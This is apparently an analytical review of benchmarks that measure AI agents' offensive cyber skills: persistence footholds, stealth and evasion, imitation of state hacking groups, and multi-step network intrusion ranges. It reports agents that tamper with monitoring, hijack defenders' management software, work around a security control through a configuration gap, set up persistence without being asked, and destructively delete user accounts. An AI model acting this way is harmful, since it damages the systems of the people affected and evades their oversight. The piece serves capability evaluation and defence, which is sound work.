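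| Application components | A server application loads an added component | 46 |
| Control and orchestration | Software that manages containers recreates the program | 38 |
| Execution-flow hijack | A legitimate program loads the wrong file | 16 |

The last category tests the technique whose name inflated the persistence score of NYU CTF Bench, and here it has to survive a restart.

Chen and colleagues score each attempt on six levels, and an agent gets credit for a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The task counts and the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

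| Level | What the checker requires | Tasks passed | Share of all 203 | Share of those that passed the level before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanism construction | The necessary files, scripts or certificates are well-formed | 152 | 74.9% | – |
| 2. Native establishment | The operating system or application has registered them | 114 | 56.2% | 75% |
| 3. Baseline activation | The foothold works before any disruption | 98 | 48.3% | 86% |
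| 4. Access independence | It works without the agent's original access | 94 | 46.3% | 96% |
| 5. Operational recovery | It returns after the checker kills processes and restarts services | 93 | 45.8% | 99% |
| 6. Reinitialization persistence | It returns after a reboot or a rebuilt container | 91 | 44.8% | 98% |

In five of the 91 tasks that passed level 6, the agent had broken one of the rules about the machine's other services. That leaves 86 successes, or 42.4%.

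### Where the attempts fail

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 117 tasks, 105 of them before the checker had disrupted anything. Only seven of the failures involved a foothold that worked at baseline but did not survive the disruption.

A quarter of the well-formed attempts failed at registration. After an agent writes a valid configuration file, the service manager still has to read it, accept it and start the program under an account with suitable permissions, and the agent has to notice when one of these steps hasn't happened. Once the system has registered the canary, surviving a reboot is comparatively easy, since most of these features exist to restart programs.

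Level 2 removes most improvised access before the disruptions start, so the fragile footholds that a CTF solver typically gets never reach levels 4 to 6. The high survival rate therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary shell would survive the disruptions.

Seven of the eight combinations of model and software that Chen and colleagues tested lost more tasks before level 1 than between levels 1 and 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lost 51 tasks before level 1 and 38 between levels 1 and 2. Chen and colleagues call registration the bottleneck because the largest drop between two levels comes there, from level 1 to level 2, but that comparison leaves out the tasks lost before level 1.

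Level 1 also accounts for most of the difference between models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed it on 47.8% of tasks, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After that, similar proportions of the two models' remaining attempts failed at each step. For both models, about three quarters of the well-formed attempts got through registration. Kimi K2.6 was not noticeably worse at keeping a foothold once it had set one up.

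Level 1 can require much more than writing a configuration file. In one task that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the checker looks for the files in their final location, so an agent that writes them correctly but can't install them still fails at level 1.

Two models' attempts at that task suggest what goes wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looked for maintenance tools on the machine, checked which ones its account was allowed to use, and read how the relevant one worked. It then wrote the files, installed them, and tested a restart before submitting. Kimi K2.6 identified the right system feature and account, but it never checked what its own account was permitted to do. It spent its remaining turns searching the machine for phrases from the instructions and wrote nothing. In ATT&CK's terms, it failed at Discovery as much as at Persistence.

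Some mechanisms are also much harder for the models than others. Average success was between 40% and 47.5% for services, application components, accounts and startup autoload, but only 19.2% for scheduled and event triggers and 16.3% for execution-flow hijacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference, because a service that fails to start usually produces an error at once, while a badly set timer may produce no error until much later.

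This is plausible, though they didn't test it by giving agents better feedback on the hard tasks. The operating system is unlikely to explain the weakness on triggers, at least, because the trigger and startup autoload categories each have 27 tasks, 12 of them on Windows. The hijack result comes from only 16 tasks, of which GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 each solved two.

### Comparing the models

All the results below come from the same basic scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

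| Model | Core tasks (203) | Defences off (128) | Defences on (128) | Several machines (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.4% | 33.6% | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 40.6% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.5% | 34.4% | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.6% | 18.8% | 5.5% | 10.8% |

The top models are too close to rank with confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only four more core tasks than Claude Sonnet 5.

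The best-of-three rule also makes every figure higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86 tasks at least once in three tries, so its average success rate per attempt is between 14% and 42%. The single-attempt rate matters because an intruder who breaks a service on the first try may not get another.

The highest published rate, 44.8%, comes from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. It isn't clear that the tool helped, because the model solved 81 tasks in Codex CLI and 86 in the basic scaffold. Chen and colleagues calculated the 44.8% rate without 22 tasks on which the tool's safety policy blocked all three attempts. If those tasks had counted as failures, the rate would have been 39.9%. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring skill, but the remaining 181 tasks may be easier or harder than the full set.

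Claude Code helped Claude Sonnet 5, mainly with the early steps. Even with six tasks excluded, the model passed level 1 on 29 more tasks with Claude Code than with the basic scaffold. That advantage shrank to 16 tasks at level 2 and seven at level 3, and the final gain was four. Much of the difficulty evidently remains even with a better tool for finding and writing files.

Each attempt had a limit of 40 turns, which is tight for an agent that has to explore an unfamiliar machine. Kimi K2.6 reached this limit in the failed attempt described above. An attacker could allow many more turns, which might raise the scores considerably.

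It is also hard to say whether 42.4% is poor by human standards, because the benchmark includes no human score. The tasks are solvable, since the researchers wrote a reference solution for each one, with AI coding assistance, and checked it by hand. But that doesn't establish how many an experienced penetration tester would solve from the same starting point in 40 turns.

### Defences that refuse changes

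For 128 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues could switch on security controls that companies use. The most common, which applies to 68 tasks, blocks installations that lack a valid cryptographic signature. Others reject container settings that break a policy, or accept only logins that a central authority has approved.

These controls cut every model's success by two thirds to three quarters. The agents often treated a refusal as an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its service to the installer four times and received the same message about missing authorisation each time.

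Some attempts still succeeded. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, got round a folder's protection by using rights its account already had elsewhere on the system. The protection was switched on, but its configuration left a gap. The 5.5% to 13.3% therefore partly reflects how well the researchers set up the defences, and a real firm might set up its own better or worse.

The pump example used an invented 40% chance that the agent would keep its foothold, which happens to be close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score without defences. Using the model's score with defences, 13.3%, instead would lower the chance of completing the whole campaign from about 8% to under 3%. This is only a rough illustration, because the share of varied tasks a model solves in three attempts is not its probability of success against one particular firm.

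### Footholds on several machines

In the 65 multi-host tasks, the agent starts on one machine and must install the canary on others that it can't reach directly. It has to go through management software or a relay, sometimes with passwords that expire or work only once. A task usually counts as solved only if the foothold on every target survives.

GPT-5.6 Sol got its installation to run on at least one target in 42 tasks and on all of them in 22. It completed a working installation on every target in 21 tasks, and the footholds survived in 19. Of its 46 failures, 43 came before it had reached every target. It reached none in 23 tasks and only some in 20. These failures are partly a problem of lateral movement, which a single-machine persistence task would not test. Claude Sonnet 5 also reached every target in 22 tasks but kept its footholds in only 12.

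GLM-5.2 had 18 successes overall and GPT-5.6 Sol had 19, but their success rates differed by type of task. On tasks that used a relay, GLM-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 13.3%. On tasks that used central management software, GLM-5.2 succeeded 22.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.0%. The relay percentages represent only seven successes for GLM-5.2 and two for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

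### From the tasks to an intrusion

The benchmark is stricter than a real intrusion because each task prescribes the mechanism, while an intruder can use any that works. If a server offered three mechanisms and an agent had an independent 40% chance of succeeding with each, it would succeed with at least one 78% of the time. The real chance would probably be lower, since an agent that never finds out what its account is allowed to do will fail with all three. Some tasks also impose conditions that an intruder could ignore, such as running the canary under a dedicated account with proper logging.

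The tasks are easier in other ways. The agent receives the program to install and usually a fairly detailed objective, and it doesn't have to decide that lasting access is worth having. This last advantage may be small, since *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in two runs of a contained experiment set up persistence without being told to.

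The bigger simplification is that nobody searches for the foothold. The checker kills the canary and restarts the machine, but it doesn't look through the list of services for an unfamiliar entry and delete it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defences are fixed in advance and don't adapt to what the agent does. The test also ends soon after the agent submits, while the spies in Mandiant's 2025 cases stayed for a median of 122 days. Surviving a reboot is necessary but far from enough for a stay that long, because over four months a firm may also replace a server, install updates that overwrite the attacker's files, or audit its accounts.

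The scores also shouldn't be taken as a limit for the models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5, and newer models have done well on other long tasks. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's tests. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. None of these results is a persistence score, but models that can complete such scenarios would probably make fewer of the mistakes that stopped Kimi K2.6. Nobody appears to have repeated the CyberPersistBench experiments, with newer models or with the original five.

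### Exploitation scores for two of the same models

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on 110 flaws in 15 web applications. The agents received only an application's address and had to find and exploit the flaws. The comparison below counts success in at least one of three attempts for both skills.

| Model | Web exploitation | Persistence, core tasks |
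|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.2% | 37.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.2% | 27.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than Kimi K2.6 in both exploitation and persistence, as expected if both depend on a general skill. But with only two models, the order would match half the time by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead was also much smaller in persistence, where it scored about 1.4 times as high as Kimi K2.6, compared with 2.2 times in exploitation.

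Both models scored higher on persistence, but this doesn't show that persistence is the easier phase. The web agents had to find what was wrong with an application, whereas the persistence agents didn't have to work out which mechanism to use. The scaffolds also differed. For the web tasks, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code and Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code, while the persistence scores come from a single scaffold.

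Liu and colleagues also built eight simulated company networks, and listed persistence among the techniques for one of them. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent that relies on a temporary connection may have to regain access before it can go further. This gives persistence a purpose it lacks in isolated tasks. But the score counts markers that the agent leaves on each compromised machine, so losing a foothold lowers the score mainly by keeping the agent from reaching more machines.

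## Experiments on staying unnoticed and untraced

A backdoor that survives every restart is of little use if an administrator finds it the next morning, so attackers need operational security, which has three parts. In the pump case, the intelligence service has to avoid detection while it looks for the drawings. It has to avoid attribution, so that if the firm finds the backdoor, it can't tell who put it there. And it has to adapt once somebody notices the intrusion, for example by going quiet or leaving before the defenders learn more.

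Staying unnoticed and staying untraced can conflict. Deleting logs may hide who the intruder was, but missing logs can alert an administrator. Attackers also value the two aims differently. A ransomware gang, for example, eventually announces itself to its victim but still wants to hide its members' identities from the police.

CTF scoring gives contestants no reason to practise staying unnoticed or untraced. Setting off an alarm doesn't lower their score, and they submit flags under their own names, so they have nothing to gain from hiding their identity. In most formats, the target doesn't react to an attack. Attack-defence contests are a partial exception, since a rival team that notices an attack can fix the flaw it exploits.

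### Google DeepMind's 50 challenges

In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at operational security than at exploitation. They looked for bottlenecks in seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the exploitation of unknown flaws. They chose the seven using incident data and Google's catalogue of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks.

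The test of the bottleneck skills used 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Since the challenges were unpublished, Gemini 2.0 Flash was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each challenge ended with a flag, and the model could run up to 30 commands. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

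| Skill | What it included | Success | Count that fits (arithmetic) | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | Avoiding discovery and attribution, adapting | 40% | 6 of 15 | 20–64% |
| Malware development | Writing attack programs | 30% | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Reconnaissance | Searching public sources, exploring networks | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 2–44% |
| Exploitation | Developing exploits, getting past protections | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 1–28% |

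Rodriguez and colleagues give the percentages but not the size of each group. The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that produce all four rates and add up to 11 of 50, assuming each challenge belongs to one group. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from those counts.

Exploitation surprisingly came last, but this may be partly luck. If the model were equally good at operational security and exploitation, a gap as large as 6 of 15 against 1 of 16 would still appear about 4% of the time. This is also the largest of six pairwise gaps, which makes luck a more plausible explanation.

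Differences in difficulty could also explain the exploitation group's 6.25% success rate. The model solved six of the ten trivial and easy challenges but only five of the other 40 (12.5%), so a low rate would be unsurprising if the exploitation group consisted mostly of medium and hard challenges. The published results don't break down difficulty by skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues tentatively suggest that operational security depended less on perfect syntax, which fits the mistakes they saw. The model often used the wrong command options, invented parameters, or got stuck trying small variations of a failed approach. On exploitation, it also often resorted to generic strategies. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, exploitation scores should rise quickly as models get better at writing long, exact sequences of commands.

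### Evasion scores in 2026

Exploitation scores have since risen a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges in three areas. Astra averaged 100% on exploitation, up from Sol's 85%, and 100% on attacks against simulated networks, up from 94%. On evasion, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes avoiding existing security and monitoring tools as part of the evasion area.

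Exploitation is now well ahead of evasion, the reverse of Gemini's order in 2025. We would expect this reversal if the syntax explanation is right, although the two sets of challenges may be too different to compare directly. Gemini's 40% and Astra's 52% don't show that models have become better at evasion.

The comparison between Sol and Astra is more useful, because both took the same kinds of challenge. Astra was clearly better at hacking, solving 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, compared with Sol's 34. But its evasion score barely differed from Sol's, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. If one general skill drove every phase, evasion should have improved too, so this is evidence against a strong version of that idea. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models from one developer, and the evasion group is at most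 a fraction of 22 challenges.

The average also doesn't show how results varied between challenges. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, and since it averaged 100% in the other two areas, the two it never solved must both have been about evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the older GPT-5.5 solved all the short challenges. Either Astra failed at something its predecessor could do, or Irregular changed the set between the two assessments.

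Irregular doesn't explain why evasion stayed flat, but poor feedback may be part of the reason. A failed exploit is usually obvious, whereas an agent that sets off an alarm may see the same response as one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for persistence, where models did worst with mechanisms that give no immediate error.

### How agents behave when nobody asks for stealth

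A model that can act stealthily may still not do so. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested what agents do when their instructions never mention stealth.

The experiments started with 11 records of AI agents working in bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In each record, the agent made a mistake a careful professional would avoid. One agent found a working access key and included it in a file it uploaded to the target, which exposed the key in the target's logs.

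Dawson and Wood turned these incidents into 14 tasks, each with a flag and with both a careful and a reckless way to reach it. They count six kinds of stealth failure:

- leaking passwords or keys
- damaging or changing the target's data
- setting off defences
- leaving identifying marks in the target's records
- letting working notes get into reports
- making unnecessary requests

Three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) read the full record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had failed. Across 771 runs by eight models, the agents reached the flag cleanly in 43.8% and recklessly in 24.5%. The first and last columns below are calculated from the published results.

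| Model | Reached the flag | Reached it cleanly | Cleanly, with all tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 53.8% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 52.5% | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50.4% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41.1% | 35% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40.0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 35.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 34.8% | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 41% | 34.8% | 30% |

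The last column matters because the models didn't attempt each task equally often. Dawson and Wood reran attempts that had failed for technical reasons and kept the extra results. The uneven numbers probably bias the comparison, though Dawson and Wood say they don't. Opus 4.8 had ten runs on each of the seven tasks where it succeeded cleanly at least once, but only five to nine on each of the seven where it never did. Weighting the tasks equally lowers its score by nine points and leaves the top four models within about five points of each other.

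On four of the 14 tasks, no model had a clean success. One of these tasks comes close to testing attribution, because the agent has to give the target an outside address to contact, and the careful choice is a temporary, anonymous one. Agents reached the flag in 70.4% of runs on this task, but always with an address that was long-lasting or traceable to the operator.

Another tests whether agents adapt when the target starts refusing requests that arrive too fast. Agents reached the flag in 21.4% of runs, but never cleanly. In one run, Opus 4.8 repeatedly told itself to be careful, meaning that it should save its remaining requests for trying more ways around the limit. This resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in the persistence tests, where it resubmitted a blocked service four times. However, the set-up made good behaviour harder, because some limits required a 60-second wait and the software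 around the agent stopped every command after 30 seconds. There was still a safe solution that needed no waiting.

### What the judges' verdicts can show

Some of the failures in *StealthBench* have more to do with harm than with stealth. In one task, an agent has to prove that a low-level account can make changes it shouldn't be able to. Trinity passed by creating a harmless test user. GPT-5.6 Sol made an existing user an administrator, then deleted all five users. The judges were surely right to call this reckless, and somebody would probably notice five missing accounts. But a real firm's monitoring might also flag an unexpected new account, and Trinity got a perfect stealth score for creating one. The benchmark holds agents to the standard of a considerate professional tester, which only partly overlaps with that of an intruder trying to stay unseen.

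The judges' accuracy is also unknown. They were unanimous on 87.9% of the runs, and their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.834, where 1 is perfect. But each judge received a description of what counted as failure on that task, which makes agreement easier, and all three judges were also among the models being tested. Dawson and Wood acknowledge that agreement shows consistency rather than accuracy, and they leave a comparison with human experts to future work. Having people recheck a sample, as in the study by Milner and colleagues, would help measure the judges' accuracy.

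The scores are therefore decent evidence that agents are careless by default, at least by this standard, but weak evidence of whether a defender would have noticed them, because none of the tasks has a defender. The scores also can't show how stealthy a model could be when told to be stealthy, because the benchmark has no version with that instruction. Dawson and Wood say that agents in the original incidents made such mistakes even when told to avoid them. Some failures clearly didn't come from ignorance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should perhaps avoid destructive changes and got the flag with a harmless request, but then altered an existing project.

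### Agents that imitate known groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a reason to be stealthy and put a defender in the network. In 20 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 played five groups that analysts link to governments: APT28, APT29 and Sandworm (Russia), APT41 (China) and Lazarus (North Korea). Each agent received a profile based on MITRE's page about its group. APT29's profile called for extreme stealth, operations lasting months or years, and a minimal trail.

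The attacks took place on two simulated networks, one belonging to a company and the other shared by a hospital and a government agency. An AI defender, either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker arrived. The contest then ran for about five and a half hours.

The defender noticed the attacker in 13 of the 20 runs, taking from eight minutes to two hours to do so. It never noticed in four, and the remaining three have no usable detection time. Scanning and password guessing usually gave the attacker away. The APT29 profile didn't make its agents especially quiet, since the defender noticed them in all four of their runs, once after only 16 minutes. But the agents had little reason to be patient, because they also had orders to take over machines and complete the exercise within hours, and being noticed carried no penalty in itself.

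Balassone and colleagues report seeing no traditional evasion techniques, such as disguising traffic or removing evidence. That claim is slightly too strong, because their list of observed techniques includes tampering with monitoring software and obscuring commands. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agents also took over the defenders' management software and sent commands through it. Such commands can pass for ordinary administration. The agents may have chosen this route for convenience, but it would still have helped them hide.

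Detection times were a poor measure of skill. One attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses without the smaller defender ever noticing, which reflects the defender's weakness more than the attacker's stealth. Early detection didn't always help. The attacker noticed after eight minutes still took over all 12 machines counted in that run. On the other network, internal barriers stopped nearly every attack, whether or not the defender had seen it.

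### Whether imitation defeats attribution

Investigators sometimes attribute an intrusion by comparing the attacker's techniques with those of known groups. On the company network, 55% to 80% of each imitator's techniques appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with a suitable model could now pass for state hackers, and that attribution by technique is breaking down.

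The percentages don't show that the agents successfully imitated their assigned groups, because there is no baseline. Many groups scan networks, guess passwords and copy credentials, so an agent playing APT29 might match APT28's profile nearly as well. To show imitation, the researchers would need to compare every run with all five profiles and find that the assigned one usually fits best. They also didn't ask human analysts to name the attacker from the evidence.

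The study better supports the conclusion that the agents were hard to tell apart. All five imitators began with the same scanning and password guessing, and differences appeared only later, in runs where the attacker got far enough. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". An investigator who saw such traces might suspect an AI agent without being able to say who was running it. That would help an attacker hide, but it wouldn't frame Russia.

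This applies only to techniques. Investigators can also recognise malware or a server from an earlier attack, and none of the agents used custom malware. The uniformity may also come from the set-up, because one model in one scaffold played every group. A smaller trial with a second scaffold, however, reproduced distinctive behaviour for APT28 and APT29. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the main scaffold and the smaller defender, so independent replication would be especially useful.

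### What would count as a fair test

A fair test would have to make noise costly. One simple scoring rule would be:

score = value of the objective, if achieved − cost per alert × number of alerts − cost per trace × number of traces

Suppose the pump drawings are worth 10 points, each alert subtracts 2 and each trace subtracts 1. A loud agent gets the drawings 90% of the time, with an average of five alerts and six traces. A quiet agent gets them 50% of the time, with an average of one alert and two traces. The loud agent would win on a CTF scoreboard, but with these penalties it averages −7 points and the quiet agent averages 1. These numbers are invented, and realistic penalties would depend on the attacker. An alert should carry a large penalty for a spy who hopes to stay for years, but it may matter little to a thief who leaves within the hour.

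In *StealthBench*, Trinity had the lowest rate of reckless successes, at 6.1%, but it also reached the flag least often. An agent that does nothing would score zero on this measure and beat a noisy agent that reaches the flag, so evaluators should also publish the success rate.

Agents should attempt the tasks both with and without being told about the penalties. Comparing the results would distinguish what agents can do from what they do by default, which none of these experiments does. The network also needs ordinary users, because an intruder can't blend in where nobody else is working. Evaluators would have to check how often the monitoring raises false alarms. They would also need experienced human testers to attempt the same tasks, because without a human result it is hard to say whether Astra's 52% on evasion is good.

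Traces need to be assessed separately, after the run. Investigators who hadn't watched the attack could receive the logs and disks and try to work out how the intruder got in, what it took and who was behind it. Hugging Face's staff had a similar job after OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems in July 2026. Scoring what investigators can reconstruct would be better than counting leftover files, since they may learn more from one careless login than from a hundred such files. To test attribution, investigators should receive evidence from both human and AI attackers without being told which is which.

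To test adaptation, the defender could block the agent's route partway through and record whether the agent stops, finds another way or repeats the blocked action. Some tests of this kind need more time than current ones allow. The imitation experiments lasted about six hours, but a spy may stay in a network for months, which is long enough for a defender to learn about a new threat and search old logs for signs of it.

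## Tests that run several phases in sequence, through to taking data

An agent can pass separate tests of exploitation, persistence and stealth and still fail at an intrusion that needs all three, because each phase depends on what the earlier ones produced. Suppose the intelligence service has a foothold on the engineer's laptop and wants the pump drawings. It needs to know the network well enough to pick the right file server, and it needs a route from the laptop to that server and a password the server accepts. A test of a single phase usually supplies these things at the start.

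An agent's notes on a real network also go out of date. An engineer might change a password, someone might take home the laptop the agent was using to reach other machines, or an administrator might move the drawings it is looking for to a new server. An agent that still relies on its old notes will waste hours on attempts that can't work, and each attempt may set off an alarm.

### Where agents lose track

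According to Help Net Security, the California State University, San Bernardino review of 111 studies found that agents often lose track of information when an attack moves from one stage to the next. They keep using old information or record a password under the wrong account. They also accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, then pass the error on to other tools and agents. The reviewers attribute most failures at lateral movement to outdated information about the network.

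Several of the paper's remedies concern the software around the model. It recommends recording where each password came from, whose it is, where the agent may try it and when it expires. It also recommends that the model that carries out an action not be the one to decide whether it succeeded. If the paper is right, better record-keeping would prevent many failures without any improvement in hacking skill.

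The review is better evidence that these failures are common in published research than that they persist in current models. The studies date from 2025 and 2026, and most used CTF challenges, deliberately vulnerable applications or small laboratories. One exception compared agents with human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The reviewers used ChatGPT to help find and screen studies, though people made the final decisions. The reviewers didn't keep their exact search queries or complete records of what they excluded, so nobody else could repeat the selection exactly.

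The reviewers set out to cover every stage of a penetration test, but their seven stages run only from reconnaissance to persistence. None of them covers deceiving employees, collecting data or taking it out. Leaving out data theft makes some sense for authorised testers, who can show a client the danger without stealing anything, but data theft is what the pump thieves care about most.

### Weak stages and weak sequences

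The reviewers argue that phase skills don't combine, citing PentestEval, a benchmark on which end-to-end attacks succeeded 31% of the time. That result is limited evidence, because the models also did poorly at the separate stages. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists PentestEval as having 346 tasks that each test one stage. The mean score was 0.41, and decision-making was the weakest stage. To show that phase skills don't combine, researchers would need agents that succeed at the separate stages but fail at the sequence.

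The 31% is surprisingly high given those stage scores. An agent with an independent 41% chance at each of three stages would complete all three only about 7% of the time. The graders of single stages may have demanded more than an attack needs. For example, an agent that finds half of a server's flaws may get a poor mark, but it needs only one of them to attack. Successes may also cluster on the easier targets. PentestEval therefore doesn't show that completing a sequence is harder than the stage scores would lead us to expect.

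Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that in an April 2025 contest, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as many as the 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. The figures come from the organiser, Hack The Box, which published them while launching a commercial range for testing AI agents. The multi-step challenges were probably also harder at each step, so the contest doesn't isolate the difficulty of combining steps.

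### Missing skill or missing software

MHBench and Incalmo, both built by Singer and colleagues, offer stronger evidence on what agents lack. MHBench's simulated company networks include data that the agent has to find and extract. Incalmo, an attack system, reached the target assets in 37 of the 40 environments in an evaluation, while the best competing system reached them in 3.

In most hacking agents, the language model writes every command. It picks a tool, sets its options, reads the output and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times in a run. In Incalmo, the language model plans in high-level steps, and a separate layer of specialised agents turns each step into commands and runs them. In the pump case, the model's plan might be to search the engineer's laptop for passwords, move to the file server and copy the drawings out.

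A gap of 37 to 3 is far too large to be luck. The models could evidently plan an attack across dozens of machines well enough, because otherwise a layer that only carries out plans would have helped very little. The competing systems were probably failing at execution and at keeping track of what they had found. This fits the mistakes Google DeepMind saw in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which often used the wrong command options. A model's low score in a basic scaffold may therefore badly understate what an attacker could do with the same model and better software.

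However, the 37 successes reflect the expertise of the people who wrote the layer as well as the model's planning, because those people decided which actions the model could choose and how to carry out each one. They also built the benchmark, so the layer's actions probably suit its networks unusually well. On a network that required an action the layer lacks, the model might have a good plan but no way to carry it out.

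It is also unclear how far better software would help elsewhere. In VulnBot, another attack system that He and colleagues list, tool errors caused only 19.7% of failures. On the persistence tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in OpenAI's coding tool than in a basic scaffold.

### How much a map helps

AgentCyberRange, by Liu and colleagues, varies how much an agent is told about company networks that contain 156 internal machines in all. At the hardest level, the agent receives only the address of an entry machine. The next level adds the network's layout, and the easiest also adds specific known flaws and hints. If an incomplete picture of the network were the main obstacle, agents should do much better when they get a correct one.

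The best of the six systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, succeeded on 31.7% of these tasks. That is about 49 machines if each internal machine counts as one task, as the benchmark's stated size of 266 implies. With more concrete hints, it succeeded on 46.3%, so a lack of information accounted for some of its failures, but it still failed on more than half of the tasks.

Stale information could still be a cause, because a map from the start of a run doesn't show which passwords the agent has collected since or which of its connections have dropped. Liu and colleagues do report that the agents failed at multi-step chains and that results varied between repeated runs.

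Some of the networks also include antivirus software, decoy machines called honeypots, or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents touched decoys and left warning signs, but they sometimes got past a defence by altering an attack. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark in the survey by He and colleagues, every agent scored zero on the tasks protected by a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The defences differ too much to compare the results directly, but agents seem to have become better at getting past automatic ones.

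### A planted route through a weak network

AISI's range The Last Ones provides the first good evidence that a model can complete a long sequence without such a layer or a human helper. Digital Watch describes it as a 32-step simulation of an intrusion into a company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and it later succeeded in six of ten runs. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 60% success rate would require more than 98% success at each step.

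The conditions favoured the model. It started with access to a small, weakly defended network, and AISI had planted an attack route through that network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once someone has gained access to the network.

Range scores also depend on the token budget. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so some failed runs might have succeeded with more. Reports should therefore state the budget alongside a range score, and failure within that budget is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

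A second AISI range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's April evaluation, Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections with ordinary office technology, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with the industrial equipment in the later steps. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in May Claude Mythos became the first frontier model to complete the range.

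### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the company's corporate, management and research parts have separate Windows account systems. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automatic protection runs on the computers.

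AISI worked on the range for five months with the American security company SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
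|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

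The models received an objective but no guidance on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A layer with a fixed list of actions could hardly have included such steps, so the newest models seem to be doing some of the work that Incalmo's layer did. AISI still expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

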